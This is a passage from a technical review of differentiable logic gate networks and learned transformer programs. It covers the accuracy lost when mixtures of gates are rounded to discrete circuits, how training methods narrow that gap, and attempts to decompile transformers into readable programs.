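The right-hand side is a different mixture, in which the heaviest gates pass on one of the inputs. The same unit therefore rounds to AND in one description and to a copy of a or b in the other. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) gives an example in which the heaviest gate isn't the one closest to the unit's actual behavior. A unit with weights of 0.4 on a, 0.3 on b and 0.3 on OR outputs 0, 0.6, 0.7 and 1 for the four pairs of bits. These outputs are closest to OR, but the unit rounds to a because a has the largest weight.

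### The discretisation gap

Researchers call the accuracy lost in rounding the discretisation gap. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues found a gap of less than 0.1 percentage points, and most units had settled on one gate. Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured it on more datasets, using networks with six layers of 64,000 units:

| Dataset | Accuracy on new images before rounding | Loss on new images (points) | Loss on training images (points) |
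|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.33% | 0.17 | 0.0 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 90.37% | 0.36 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 52.04% | 1.31 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 23.86% | 0.76 | 3.05 |

These gaps are small, which suggests that training ended near a discrete circuit. But the CIFAR-10 networks lost no accuracy on their training images and more than a point on new ones, so how close a network seems to its rounded version depends on the inputs. Changes can also cancel out. If rounding corrects 50 answers out of 10,000 and makes 60 correct ones wrong, the gap is only 0.1 points.

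Yousefi and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 12 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that the gap grew with depth and took longer to shrink during training. In a trained network, 49.81% of the units, mostly in the early layers, were still about as mixed as untrained units. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* attributes the poor results of deep networks to the use of 16 weights per unit. A unit's behaviour depends on only four numbers, its outputs for the four pairs of bits, so many sets of weights describe the same unit. Describing each unit with four parameters instead of 16 reduced the number of training steps needed by a factor of 8.5.

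### Pure units in a mixed network

A network's output can be far from that of its rounded version even when every unit has almost settled on one gate. Gerlach (2026) proves this by construction in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 units each put a weight of 0.99 on the gate that always outputs 0 and 0.01 on the gate that always outputs 1. Each unit outputs 0.01, and the network sums these to get 10, the correct answer. Rounding turns every unit into a constant 0, so the rounded network outputs 0. With 100,000 units and weights of 0.9999 and 0.0001, each unit is even closer to a single gate, but the error is still 10.

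But a discrete network with exactly ten units set to 1 also outputs 10, so the mixture computes the same function as one discrete program but rounds to a different one. A large discretisation gap shows that the network relied on its mixtures, but some discrete program may still match it. Gerlach therefore distinguishes this gap from the discrete optimality gap, which compares the rounded network with the best discrete network of the same design.

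Gerlach also rounded single units in image classifiers while leaving the other units mixed. The degree of mixing in a unit hardly predicted how much the loss would change when that unit was rounded. In one design, the rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.37, depending on the layer. The change in the unit's output multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to that output was a better predictor, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.99. So rounding a nearly pure unit may change the loss much more than rounding one that is half AND and half OR. Measuring how far a network is from a program requires knowing how its later layers transform each rounding error.

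### Closing the gap

Yousefi and colleagues cut the gap by 98% by training the network more as it would be used after rounding. At each step, they added random noise to every unit's 16 parameters and used only the gate whose parameter was then highest. Picking a single gate gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they calculated the slopes as if the unit were still a mixture, a method called the straight-through estimator. Training was also up to 4.5 times faster, and no unit remained as mixed as an untrained one. The noise alone reduced the gap, but picking a single gate as well reduced it further.

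Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact Boolean Networks*, round the convolutional layers one at a time during training, starting with the first, so the later layers can adapt to receiving bits. By the end, often more than 90% of units have one dominant option. This figure reflects the method as well as the task, because the procedure gives a new set of options to any unit that fails to settle on one.

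Gerlach compared several schedules for fixing gates in image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In one design, fixing every gate after 400,000 of 600,000 training steps gave a final accuracy of 66.41%, compared with 64.63% when the gates were rounded only at the end. A schedule that fixed a gate only when this was likely to reduce the loss reached 66.25%. Having discrete gates during training apparently matters more than exactly when they are introduced.

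Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, divides the gap between the network in training and the final circuit into two errors, one from choosing one gate and one from then calculating with whole bits instead of fractions. Gerlach notes that the second error disappears if the inputs are bits. In that case, using the chosen gates throughout training removes the gap, as *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) does.

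A gap of zero is useful to an engineer, but here the method guarantees it, so it is not evidence that continuous training ends near a program. The method also makes the parameter-to-function map discontinuous, because with hard choices the function jumps when one gate overtakes another. The representation problem assumes that this map is continuous.

### Transformers that convert to code

The same approach can produce readable code. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts a transformer so that every part corresponds to a few lines of Python. The network stores intermediate results as separate named variables. Most attention heads use a fixed rule to find one position and copy a variable from it, while others count matches. The remaining layers are lookup tables.

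During training, each choice of variable or rule is a random, weighted mixture of the options, and a number called the temperature controls how even the mixture is. Without the randomness, if two options have parameters that differ by d, the larger one's share at temperature τ is

1/(1 + e^(−d/τ)).

If d is 0.04, the shares at a temperature of 1 are about 0.51 and 0.49, as in the AND and OR unit. They are 0.60 and 0.40 at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.98 and 0.02 at 0.01. Training starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it, which makes the change from one option to the other steeper, but the change remains continuous at every temperature above zero. The programmers then keep the most likely option for each choice and convert the result to Python.

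On short inputs, Friedman and colleagues got more than 99% accuracy on five of seven tasks, including sorting and reversing a list. Accuracy was 98.4% on a harder counting task and 75.69% on ranking symbols by how often they appeared. Standard transformers did better on most of the tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, which failed to find perfect programs that they could write by hand for many of the tasks. But the restricted network did better than a standard transformer at finding names of people, places and organisations in news articles, scoring 76.1 to 70.5 on a standard measure.

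Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) tested these networks more strictly in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, counting an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. On the ranking task, the networks got 82.89% of individual symbols right but only 16.45% of complete answers. Better training examples and other changes helped a lot on some tasks, raising the share of fully correct answers on the addition task from 2.73% to 76.30%.

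The clearest evidence about mixtures comes from a network partway through learning addition. While its choices were still mixed, it got 90.50% of complete answers right, but the program extracted from the same weights got 14.16%. The network had a good method for addition that differed from the one in its nearest program, so a label based on rounding would have described it badly. As training continued and the temperature fell, accuracy dropped to 56.12%. On the harder counting task, all five networks exceeded 99.89% accuracy while mixed, but only one had perfect accuracy after becoming discrete.

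Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, observed this process in another restricted transformer, whose variables are ordinary numbers. They lowered the temperature from 10 to 0.1 and compared the loss when choices were mixed with the loss when they were hard. The mixed loss fell first, and the difference between the two losses fell slightly later, as the choices settled. The network therefore reached a working mixture before a working program, and the falling temperature then pushed it towards the program.

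Zhang and colleagues turned each attention head into a rule such as "copy the previous number" and fitted a formula to each small calculation. The resulting code was perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers. It scored 67% on one division task and 2% on simulating motion in a magnetic field. Zhang and colleagues say they gave up some of the transformer's range to make the code readable, and that calculations combining information from many positions may need more layers as inputs get longer.

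The choice of parts also affected which algorithm the network learned. To find the larger of two numbers, the network normally calculated y + relu(x − y), but when Zhang and colleagues removed the units that do arithmetic, it learned to copy the larger number.

Rounded networks are still partly continuous and hard to understand. The last layer of both designs keeps continuous weights, and Zhang and colleagues drop variables whose weights fall below a cut-off. Lee and colleagues could explain particular errors in their ranking programs, which have more than 2,000 lines each, but couldn't recover the whole algorithm. Even so, an exact program can be tested precisely. One counting program passed every sampled test but gave the wrong answer for a list of seven 4s, because it had no output label for seven. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts, retrained five networks, and confirmed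 that each was right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols.

### Ordinary networks have no list of operations

An ordinary transformer has no built-in list of operations to round to, so an investigator has to supply one. The measured distance to the nearest discrete operation can depend on that list. If the list contains only AND and OR, the unit with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 is almost as far from a discrete operation as it can be. If the list also contains "take the average of the inputs", the unit is within 0.01 of that operation for every input. The shares of competing algorithms also depended on which algorithms were chosen as pure.

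Ordinary training also doesn't include hard choices or a falling temperature, so gaps in networks trained with these methods don't show whether ordinary networks end up near programs or rely on mixtures. Small gaps may result from the methods themselves, and large gaps may arise because the restrictions made a discrete solution harder to find.

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, come closest to a test on ordinary networks. They trained small standard transformers and rewrote them as programs in a language designed to match transformer operations. Such a program always exists if certain steps that rescale the activations are close enough to linear, so we learn little about the network from its existence. The program for a four-layer network that found the most frequent character in a string had 16,201,616 lines.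 Huang and colleagues then removed everything that made little difference to the output, which left three lines that count the characters and choose the one with the highest count.

Huang and colleagues counted a short program as a success if it gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. For algorithmic tasks, their method succeeded with the networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training, and failed with the rest. This suggests that some ordinary networks end up near simple programs, and that these are the ones that generalise. The pattern was weaker for networks that recognised strings following formal rules, where the method succeeded for 9 of the 14 rules on which networks handled longer inputs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program that exists, so the five failures don't rule out that those networks were running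 one.
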